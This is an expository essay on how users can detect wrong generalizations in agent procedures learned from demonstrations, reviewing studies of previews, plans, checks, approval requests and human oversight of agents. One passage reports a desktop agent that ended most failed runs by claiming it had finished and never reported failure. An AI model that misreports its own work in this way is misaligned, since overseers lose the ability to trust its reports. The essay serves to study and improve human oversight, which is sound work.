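Eager, which Allen Cypher built at Apple, showed its guess by turning the item it predicted the user would choose next green. It ran in the background of HyperCard, a program that stored information on stacks of virtual cards, and looked for repetition in the user's actions. Cypher (1991) explains in *EAGER* that it never asked the user for information. Instead, it treated choosing the green item as confirmation and used any other action to revise its program.

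Cypher's chapter *Eager*, in *Watch What I Do*, describes a user listing the subjects of her messages. She copies the first subject, types "1." and pastes the subject after it, then does the same for the second message with "2.". When she opens the third message, an icon appears and the subject turns green. She carries on by hand, sees that Eager also predicts that she will type "3.", and eventually clicks the icon to have Eager finish the list.

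The first message's subject was two words long and the second's was four, so Eager inferred that it should copy everything from the second word of the line to the last. That rule is awkward to read, but the user can easily check it by seeing whether the right words turn green on the next message.

Cypher asked seven people to do three repetitive tasks each, without telling them anything about Eager. They completed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly in HyperCard, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the highlighting. Three others did several more steps by hand first, and one never clicked it. All the participants were uncomfortable when Eager took over. Cypher therefore added a stepping mode, in which Eager pauses for confirmation before each action, and had Eager save a copy of any stack it was about to change.

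The study showed that most people could work out how to use Eager without instruction. Cypher left for a later field study the questions of how often Eager's programs differed from what users wanted and how users reacted to those differences.

For the expense claim, an agent could mark the row its rule selects when the user opens the April list. This would test the rule on a case she hadn't demonstrated, with almost no extra work for her, since she has to file the claim anyway. If the agent marked the courier's paid invoice, she could see the mistake before it did any harm. But in an ordinary month, the rules "newest" and "unpaid" would select the same row. If they differ in one month out of four, she has a 42% chance of watching the agent for three months without seeing a case that separates them.

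Marking the next item also can't show where a procedure will stop. Cypher gives the example of a user who wants to delete the documents in one folder and is shocked when the system deletes every document on the disk. Each highlighted document in the folder would have looked right. To reduce this risk, Eager stopped at the end of the first group of items, such as the current stack.

### Describing the steps

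WebRobot, the loop-finding tool described earlier, showed users its next action but not its program. *MIWA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method but adds a plain-language description of the program. If a user is collecting store details, MIWA might show her that it will find a list of matching elements and get the text of "PHONE" for each one. When she points at "PHONE" in the description, MIWA highlights all the phone numbers it has matched on the page. She can also run the program one item at a time.

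The highlighting works well for loops because it covers items the user hasn't demonstrated. If MIWA had matched some fax numbers too, she would see them highlighted. It is less useful for a single click. MIWA describes a click as "Click" followed by the text of the element the program finds. Suppose one program finds the March invoice by its position and another by a label in the page's code. Both find the same link, so MIWA would describe both as "Click INV-2207" and highlight the same row.

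Chen and colleagues compared MIWA with Rousillon, which displays its programs as visual blocks. They recruited 24 computer science students, ten of whom had never written a web automation script. Each student did one task with each tool and had 20 minutes per task. The three possible tasks were collecting the prices of 25 stocks, collecting details of garages across several pages, and looking up a list of attorneys.

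The students took an average of 3 minutes 58 seconds with MIWA, compared with 8 minutes 44 seconds with Rousillon. All 24 finished with MIWA and 23 with Rousillon. They rated their confidence in MIWA's programs at 6.50 out of 7, compared with 5.58 for Rousillon's, and 21 preferred MIWA overall.

The tools differed in several ways, so the study can't show how much the descriptions contributed. The students rated the highlighting as the most useful feature and the descriptions second. The higher confidence is also hard to interpret. Nearly everyone in both conditions ended up with a working program, so the study doesn't show whether MIWA's users would have been less confident in a wrong one.

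MIWA also shows only the shortest program it finds. Three of the researchers tried it on 29 other tasks, and each solved 21 or 22, partly because the correct program wasn't always the shortest. A user shown the wrong program might realize from its description that it's wrong, but unlike a FlashProg user, she couldn't pick an alternative.

### Drawing the workflow

*ALLOY*, from October 2025, presents the procedure as a diagram. Each box is a subtask with written instructions for an agent, and arrows show which subtasks depend on others. The user can add, remove or reconnect boxes, rewrite a box's instructions, or record its subtask again.

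A diagram makes the order of the work easy to check. In ALLOY's user study, one workflow ran two independent subtasks in sequence, and the user rearranged them to run in parallel before trying it. Another workflow searched for travel with the wrong departure information, but the user found this only in the results. The diagram's structure was fine, and the error was in how an agent carried out one step.

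The choice of invoice would be just as easy to miss. The rules "newest" and "unpaid" would produce the same diagram, perhaps "Download invoice", "Fill in claim" and "Submit". ALLOY prompts the model to use as few boxes as possible and warns of a penalty for using too many, so choosing the invoice is unlikely to get its own box.

The user could still open the "Download invoice" box and read its instructions. At first, they repeat the values and steps from the recording. When she asks for a new version of the task, a model replaces the old values and, following its prompt, leaves out the detailed steps. If she had corrected a step to say "click the unpaid invoice", that correction could disappear from the version that runs in April.

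Twelve people aged 20 to 24 did three tasks in the study: posting about a trip on social media, planning a weekend away, and gathering news about US visa rules. Each person demonstrated one task to ALLOY, built a diagram by hand for another, and wrote a prompt for a single agent for the third. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

| Task | ALLOY | Diagram built by hand | Prompt |
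|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

ALLOY's lead over prompting came entirely from the easiest task. On the two harder tasks, participants still rated ALLOY higher for overall experience, at 6.1 out of 7 versus 4.0 for prompting. With four people per cell, differences of one or two people could easily be due to chance. Counting satisfied participants is also a poor test of whether the diagram reveals mistakes, since anyone who missed a wrong generalization would have counted as satisfied.

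ALLOY updates the diagram while the user is demonstrating, but only two of the 12 participants noticed it changing. People busy with a task probably won't check a second display, so it seems better to ask them to review the procedure after they finish recording.

### Reading a skill and previewing it

The skill that Codex drafts has an advantage over a diagram because, according to OpenAI, it covers the inputs the workflow needs as well as its steps. If the month is an input and the category isn't, the user can see that the skill treats the month as variable and the category as fixed.

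The steps may be less clear. Each line in this table accurately describes the March click, but the lines lead to different invoices on the earlier test page, the April list sorted by amount.

| Step in the skill | Invoice the agent would claim for in April |
|---|---|
| "Download the top invoice" | Stationery firm, £460, paid |
| "Download the newest invoice" | Courier, £390, paid |
| "Download Acme's invoice" | Acme, £310, paid |
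| "Download the unpaid invoice" | Caterer, £240, unpaid |
| "Download the invoice" | Any of the four |

The last version is the hardest to check because a user who thinks of the task as claiming for the unpaid invoice will probably read "the invoice" that way, and nothing in the sentence would show her the mistake. "Download the newest invoice" does show it, but she might still accept that wording if she is thinking of March, when the newest invoice was the right one.

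A preview on the April list avoids both problems. The agent could run the skill, stop before submitting, and report that it would claim £390 for the courier's invoice. The user then only has to see that it is the wrong invoice, without recognizing that a phrase is ambiguous or imagining a month when two rules give different results.

The preview, like a good question, needs a well-chosen case. The agent could find a case for either by comparing several candidate skills on old or made-up lists.

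The Birch invoice from an earlier section would make a good preview because it tests all four choices at once. The agent might report that it would claim £640, save the invoice as "Birch-April", file it under "Office" and submit the claim. If the user's company requires approval for claims of £500 or more, the user could see that "submit" is wrong.

The next table compares the designs on two errors. In the first, the agent has learned "newest" instead of "unpaid". In the second, it doesn't know about the £500 limit.

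| Design | Would "newest" look different from "unpaid"? | Would the missing limit show? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the next item | Only in a month when they select different rows | Only if the user realizes "Submit" is wrong on a large claim |
| MIWA's description and highlighting | Not on the March page, if both rules find the same link | No |
| ALLOY's diagram | Only in the instructions inside a box, if they mention the rule | No, because ALLOY doesn't support conditions |
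| Skill file | Only if the text names the rule | Only as an omission |
| Preview of the Birch invoice | Yes, the agent would choose a different invoice | Yes, the agent would plan to submit a £640 claim |

A preview shows what the agent does in one run, but it may do something different in the next. If a skill contains only the instruction "Download the invoice", the agent might choose the unpaid invoice in the preview and the newest one in a later run. Once the user approves the result, the agent should write the rule it used into the skill and show her the new wording. The preview also has to avoid side effects, which is easy if the agent can stop before the last click but harder if an earlier step sends a message or removes an invoice from the list.

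In OpenAI's guide, the user reviews the skill and then runs it in a new thread, without a preview first. She could still preview a run by asking Codex to use the skill on an old invoice and stop before submitting.

### Checks while the agent works

Even with a good preview, a procedure can go wrong on an unexpected page. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds checks to each step of a web workflow. The agent first tries a task that the user has described in words, and several variations of it, five times each. The system then turns the failures into conditions to check before or after an action, and the successes into fallback actions to try when a check fails.

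During a run, a model checks a screenshot to determine whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent retries the step up to three times using the fallback actions. If the retries fail, the system shows the user where the agent got stuck, why, and what might help.

The researchers tested this on 15 tasks and variations of them, using agents based on GPT-4o. Average success rates were:

- 24.2% with only the task description
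- 41.4% with a record of a successful run
- 48.6% with a plan learned from successful runs
- 50.1% with the checks but no fallback actions, so that the agent had to work out its own way to recover
- 70.1% with the checks and the fallback actions

The checks on their own seem to have added little to an ordinary plan. Most of the improvement came from giving the agent something specific to do when a check failed. Without that help, agents tended to repeat their first mistake. The figures are approximate because a model judged which runs had succeeded, and it agreed with a human on only 78% of the 45 judgments the researchers audited.

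These checks mostly target execution errors. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tried to add adults to a hotel booking by clicking the "+" next to "children". In another, it chose a round trip when the user had asked for a one-way flight. In both cases, the user's instructions specified the right result, so a check could compare the screen with those instructions.

By contrast, a check based on the same misreading as the procedure will pass, as Codex's checks did in the earlier example. An agent that has learned to claim for the newest invoice would just confirm that it had done so.

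More general checks would often pass as well. Each UI-Mate subtask has a completion criterion. In the earlier example, the agent had to have saved the invoice under the supplier's name and the month, and any of April's four invoices could meet that criterion. MIWA warns the user when an element is missing, empty, in an unusual format or a duplicate of the last one, but a paid invoice would trigger none of these warnings.

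A check needs information from outside the recording to catch a misreading. The user could provide it, for example by telling the agent to make sure an invoice is unpaid before downloading it. Liu and colleagues have a model turn this kind of guidance into new checks for later runs. Company records could also help. If the agent looked up whether anyone had already paid an invoice, it would stop before claiming for the courier's invoice, even if its rule for choosing invoices was still wrong. A second model that writes a check from the same recording is less reliable. It may make the same mistake as the first, and if the two disagree, the recording can't show which is right.

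Learning checks by trial and error would also be difficult for an expense claim. For a flight search, the 20 practice runs took about 53 minutes if the agent did them one after another. Twenty practice runs of an expense claim could submit 20 claims, unless the agent had a test version of the portal or always stopped before submitting. All 15 tasks in the main test involved finding information, so repeating them did no harm.

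Nine people at a large company also reviewed recordings of agents working with and without the checks. Seven found the checks' messages helpful for understanding what the agent had done or where it had gone wrong, and none found them unhelpful. One explained that if you know from the checks where the agent is likely to fail, you don't have to watch everything it does. This saves effort in finding execution errors, but it could be a disadvantage when the agent has misread the user's intent, because the user would be watching the steps the agent found difficult and could miss a mistaken step that is easy to carry out, such as clicking the newest invoice.

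### Approval before consequential actions

Some agents ask the user to approve important actions, such as payments, before carrying them out. Magentic-UI, the agent framework that ReUseIt is built on, does this. Approval gives the user a last chance to catch an error while it is still easy to fix. Unlike a preview, an approval request always concerns the real case, so it can reveal a wrong generalization in the first month it would cause an error.

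Whether a confirmation request reveals the mistake depends on what it contains. "Submit a £390 claim?" gives the user almost no information about which invoice the agent chose. The request could instead include the courier's name, the invoice's paid status in the portal, and the agent's reason for choosing it, which was that it was the newest. But an agent that overlooked payment status might leave it out. It would be safer to show the user the whole list with the chosen row marked, as Eager would have done, so that she can see the caterer's unpaid invoice herself.

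One person who tried ReUseIt asked to see what the agent had considered before it acted, and another asked to see what it had decided not to do.

The agent also has to pause for approval at the right points. Eager's stepping mode paused before every action. That would be tedious in a claim that takes dozens of clicks, and users may start approving requests out of habit. Asking only before the final submission is less work, but by then the agent may already have marked the wrong invoice as processed.

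Asking for approval also can't reveal actions that the agent wrongly omits. Suppose the agent has wrongly learned to leave repair bills as drafts. In a month with a repair bill, it would save the draft and finish without asking for approval, and the user might not find out until someone asked why she hadn't claimed for the repair. A short report after each run, listing what the agent submitted and what it left alone, would show her these omissions.

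### Repairing the procedure

Once the user sees an error, she can correct part of the procedure or record the whole task again. Recording again is simple, but it takes longer and she may make new mistakes. In the MIWA study, eight students failed on their first attempt with MIWA. They could undo or edit single actions in the recording, and took an average of 2 minutes 8 seconds to finish. The 15 students who got stuck with Rousillon restarted, and took 4 minutes 31 seconds after the first failure.

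CHINLE, which Chen and Weld presented in 2008, took a similar approach for systems that learn from several demonstrations. According to *Error-Tolerant Version Space Algebra* (Creswick and Novstrup, 2010), CHINLE showed users the sequence of demonstrations so they could withdraw or correct a bad one. This matters for a learner like SMARTedit, where one mistake in a demonstration can eliminate every candidate procedure.

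Creswick and Novstrup point out that the method works only if the user can tell which demonstration was wrong. They wanted to teach a system to black out parts of images, and users can't see that a rectangle is one pixel too wide. They therefore had the system accept any rule that came close enough to the user's rectangles. This slowed learning. In simulations, the system needed 13 imprecise examples on average, compared with two perfect ones for the standard method. In practice, four or five were usually enough.

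The invoice error is different because the March demonstration is correct. The user would find no faulty step to fix, and recording another ordinary month wouldn't rule out the "newest" interpretation either.

She needs to change the rule instead. With a skill file, she can replace "newest" with "unpaid" in seconds once she has worked out what the agent misunderstood. She could also correct the agent's choice in April by clicking the caterer's invoice. That would rule out "newest", but the agent could still misread the correction and conclude, for example, that it should always claim for the caterer. Giving the reason as well is safer.

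Working out what went wrong can be slow. Before building ReUseIt, Liu and colleagues gave six people recordings of three failed web tasks each. On average, participants spent about 15 minutes finding the problems and another 15 editing the agents' instructions. Their edits raised the success rate by only about five percentage points. Most of the failures were execution errors, such as a missed filter, which may be harder to fix with instructions than a wrong rule.

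After any repair, the agent should run the new procedure on the cases it has already seen. For example, "claim for the invoice in the fourth row" would give the right result in April but the wrong one in March, while "claim for the unpaid invoice" works in both months.

Fixing the skill doesn't fix the claims the agent has already submitted. Eager's users could go back to the saved copy of a stack, but correcting an expense claim may require a call to the finance department. If the user finds the error in June, the agent could apply the corrected rule to the lists from April and May and show her any claims where it would have chosen a different invoice.

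## Can users catch a wrong generalization?

All of these repairs depend on someone noticing the error first. No one seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to have people record a task, give some of them a skill with a plausible wrong rule and others a correct one, and count how many in each group object. The available evidence comes from people judging other things, such as programs inferred from examples, plans written by language models, finished runs of web agents, and requests for permission. Several studies also recorded people's confidence, which was often a poor guide to whether they were right.

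### Tools that learn from examples

Some of the studies closest to this question did not measure whether users catch wrong generalizations. In *Programming by Example* (2018), Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues tested StriSynth, a research tool that learns file-handling scripts from a few examples. Twenty-seven IT professionals did the same three jobs with StriSynth and with PowerShell, a standard scripting language: extracting file names from a listing, moving image files to a folder, and printing the PDFs from a mixed list. They were faster on average with StriSynth, significantly so on two of the jobs. But they rated PowerShell as more helpful, without knowing how long they had taken with either tool.

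StriSynth lets users try a learned script on new file names before relying on it, which is a good way to expose a wrong generalization. But Santolucito and colleagues didn't report how often the tool learned a wrong script or how often users noticed. They timed people and asked for ratings, without defining "helpful". People may have liked knowing exactly what their PowerShell script would do, having written it themselves, but the study can't show this.

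Paynter likewise tested whether people could use Familiar and whether they would choose it over other tools. Familiar let users examine and change a wrong prediction, but they first had to notice that it was wrong. The FlashProg study provides better evidence because it counted the errors people left in their results.

Another tool, ColDeco, helps people inspect a spreadsheet column that a language model has programmed, without reading the code. *Co-audit* (2023), a paper on tools for double-checking AI output, gives the example of a program meant to produce people's initials. The user can split the calculation into helper columns, each described in words, and see the first and middle initials joined before the last one is added. ColDeco also summarizes the rows so the user can quickly find any that need a closer look. These might include rows for people with no middle name, where a program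 that worked on the first few names could easily fail.

### Plans and explanations that look right

A user reviewing a new skill is reading something like a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans. Its 248 participants worked on six simulated everyday tasks, such as making a payment or planning a trip. For each task, a language-model agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, and some could correct the agent at each step.

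The researchers asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and participants mostly did, whether the plan was correct or flawed. On the tasks with correct plans, 75% to 97% of the answers expressed trust, depending on the task and on what participants could change. On the tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of the answers expressed distrust.

The low figures understate how well people judged the plans, because a plan counted as correct only if it got the top mark. With one flawed plan, the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. People's misjudgment was clearer with a plan that put two actions into one step. The agent missed one of the actions, and nobody who had to use the plan unchanged got the right result, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of another distrusted it.

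The travel task is closer to the invoice problem. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the written request. Letting participants correct the agent's steps raised the share of runs that ended correctly from 3%–6% to 22%–23%. More than three-quarters of the runs with corrections allowed still went wrong, even though participants could have compared the itinerary with the request.

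On the three tasks with correct plans, participants who could edit the plans also made them worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Users who are invited to review a skill could similarly make it worse by changing a rule that was right.

Warnings and bonuses don't make people reliable reviewers either. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a language model's analyses of sales data. For each task, the participants saw a plain-English explanation of the analysis, but not the code, and a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. They first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

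They still missed many flaws that could lead to bad decisions, including some serious ones that none of the ten people noticed. They flagged errors in the explanation more often than omissions. For example, most of them didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. A user could similarly overlook the missing £500 limit in a skill, even if she knows her company's policy well.

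People may also value a chance to review even when it doesn't improve the result. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent. In one condition, the agent asked clarifying questions and showed an editable plan before starting. Participants preferred this condition and refined less afterwards, but the researchers found no notable difference in the finished workbooks. The tasks were open-ended and had no planted errors, so the study doesn't measure error detection. But it suggests that users' satisfaction with a review step isn't good evidence that the step catches mistakes.

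### Checking a finished run

If users miss an error in the instructions, they may still see it in what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, which gives users a written record and screenshots of each run. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate but still didn't get the right answer.

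The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. This mistake resembles a wrong generalization because the agent filled a gap in the request with a sensible guess that might be wrong for the user.

Some errors were also a matter of opinion. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. In a different task, one of these participants saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five were enough. An expense claim leaves less room for opinion, but the person checking it might still not have decided what the agent should do when two invoices are unpaid.

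In the second study, participants judged finished runs using one of three kinds of summary. They correctly rejected wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A summary of a recorded skill could be even more convincing, because the user followed that process herself when she recorded it. None of these studies asked people to check a summary of their own demonstration, so this is only a plausible extension of the result.

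The third study tested a new interface that combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants judged four runs with this interface and four with the old one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The table shows the results. The counts of accepted and rejected answers aren't in the paper but follow from its averages.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
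|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. They caught no more errors with the new interface, but they were more confident when they missed one. With the old interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were about as confident as those who rejected one (3.6 and 3.5). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the results are a reason for designers to measure how many errors users catch as well as how confident they are.

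An agent's closing message is an even weaker basis for judgment. *CURA* (2026), which presents an alarm system for desktop agents, reports on 71 failed runs by one agent. The agent ended 64 of them by saying it had finished, and it never reported failure. An agent that had claimed for the courier's paid invoice would have even less reason to report a problem, because it would have followed its own rule correctly.

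### From checking to checking the right thing

The most detailed account of how people miss errors comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the supplied tests, much as a wrong generalization works on the demonstrated case. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

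Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got in each task:

| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
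| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who didn't run a relevant test. Nearly everyone checked something, but checking the wrong thing was the most common reason users missed an error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a canceled charge would not. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

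A user who has just recorded the March claim has the same problem. Running the skill on March again is like running the supplied example, and she has no reason to look for a month that could expose the "newest" rule unless she already suspects it.

Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair rather than on checking. In the last Magentic-UI study, many participants checked an answer by doing the task themselves. For an expense claim, a careful check means opening the portal and finding the unpaid invoice, which is much of the work the user wanted to hand over.

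People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. To find out whether a user has reviewed a skill, it might therefore be better for a system to ask what she checked than whether she is happy with the skill.

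The 39% figure isn't a general rate for human oversight. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Participants also had written requirements to compare with the code, while someone reviewing a recorded skill knows what she wanted but usually hasn't written it down.

### Approving requests out of habit

Coding agents also provide the best figures on approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At some point, 62% of users had used a mode that skips the requests or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. OpenAI says that some Codex users approve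 commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue, a lack of expertise or both.

Careful reviewers can still have a high approval rate. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, and plans interrupt them less often.

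Planted errors are a better measure of whether users catch mistakes. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

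This decline is consistent with people no longer paying attention after many harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at their jobs. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, which replaces most approval requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

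An automated check of this kind is unlikely to catch the wrong invoice. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and a £390 expense claim seems routine. As Anthropic first described it, the check received only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the contents of pages the agent had read, so it would have had no direct way to detect that the courier's invoice was already paid. In October 2026, Anthropic said the automated check would become the default in most of its apps on several plans, so users may see fewer approval requests in office work too.

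The effect of many requests in one session doesn't apply directly to a skill that runs once a month. A user who approves one claim a month won't get tired of clicking, but after several correct claims in a row, she may stop checking carefully before the first wrong one appears. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

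Their experiment provides some evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers treat the result as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty.

However, participants in the same experiment fixed more of the silent defects after they saw, halfway through, how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They didn't make extra checks any more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

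Experienced users of Claude Code may also be shifting their attention instead of losing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of real usage in which new users let Claude run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users were less inclined to approve each step but interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. That is a sensible way to watch for an agent that gets stuck or tries something odd, but it would work less well for a claim that goes smoothly, with a real invoice, a matching amount and a well-named file.

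### What users notice when they see the right case

People do find errors when the evidence is concrete and easy to see. In the programming experiment, participants who had produced evidence of the defect recognized it in 30 of 35 cases (86%). Most of them had thought of the revealing test themselves, so they probably understood the task better than the others. If an agent gave everyone such a test, the rate might be lower than 86%, but it could still be well above 39%.

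Virk and Liu found something similar when they recruited 18 more professionals and divided each explanation of the sales analyses into clearly separated steps. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people who read the separated steps noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read the original text.

When the researchers added two technical alternatives to each step, only four of nine participants noticed the flaw. The alternatives seemed to help people find flaws in some other tasks, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. The layout alone helped substantially only with the pricing flaw, which was fairly obvious.

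These results support showing the user a preview of a particular claim instead of asking her to read a rule, because a claim for a paid invoice is a visible mismatch, like the single price in a range. She would also have an advantage over most participants in these studies because she knows her suppliers and which bills she still has to claim for, while they were checking invented tasks against someone else's requirements. But the participants knew they were in a study and were often warned to look for mistakes, while someone filing a routine claim mainly wants to finish it.

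The detection rates also give a rough idea of how long an error could last. If a user has the same chance c of catching each wrong claim, the average number that go through before she catches one is:

(1 − c) / c

If she catches wrong claims at the 39% rate from the programming tasks, about 1.5 go through before she catches one. At the testers' 13.6% rate, about 6.4 do. If "newest" and "unpaid" select different invoices in one month out of four, she would catch the error after an average of about 10 months at the 39% rate and about 29 months at the 13.6% rate.

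The formula assumes that each wrong claim gives her a new chance to notice the error. If she missed the first one because she was in a hurry, she may well catch the next. But if she believes that "the latest invoice" describes what she does, she will probably approve the second wrong claim for the same reason she approved the first, and the error could last until the finance department finds it.
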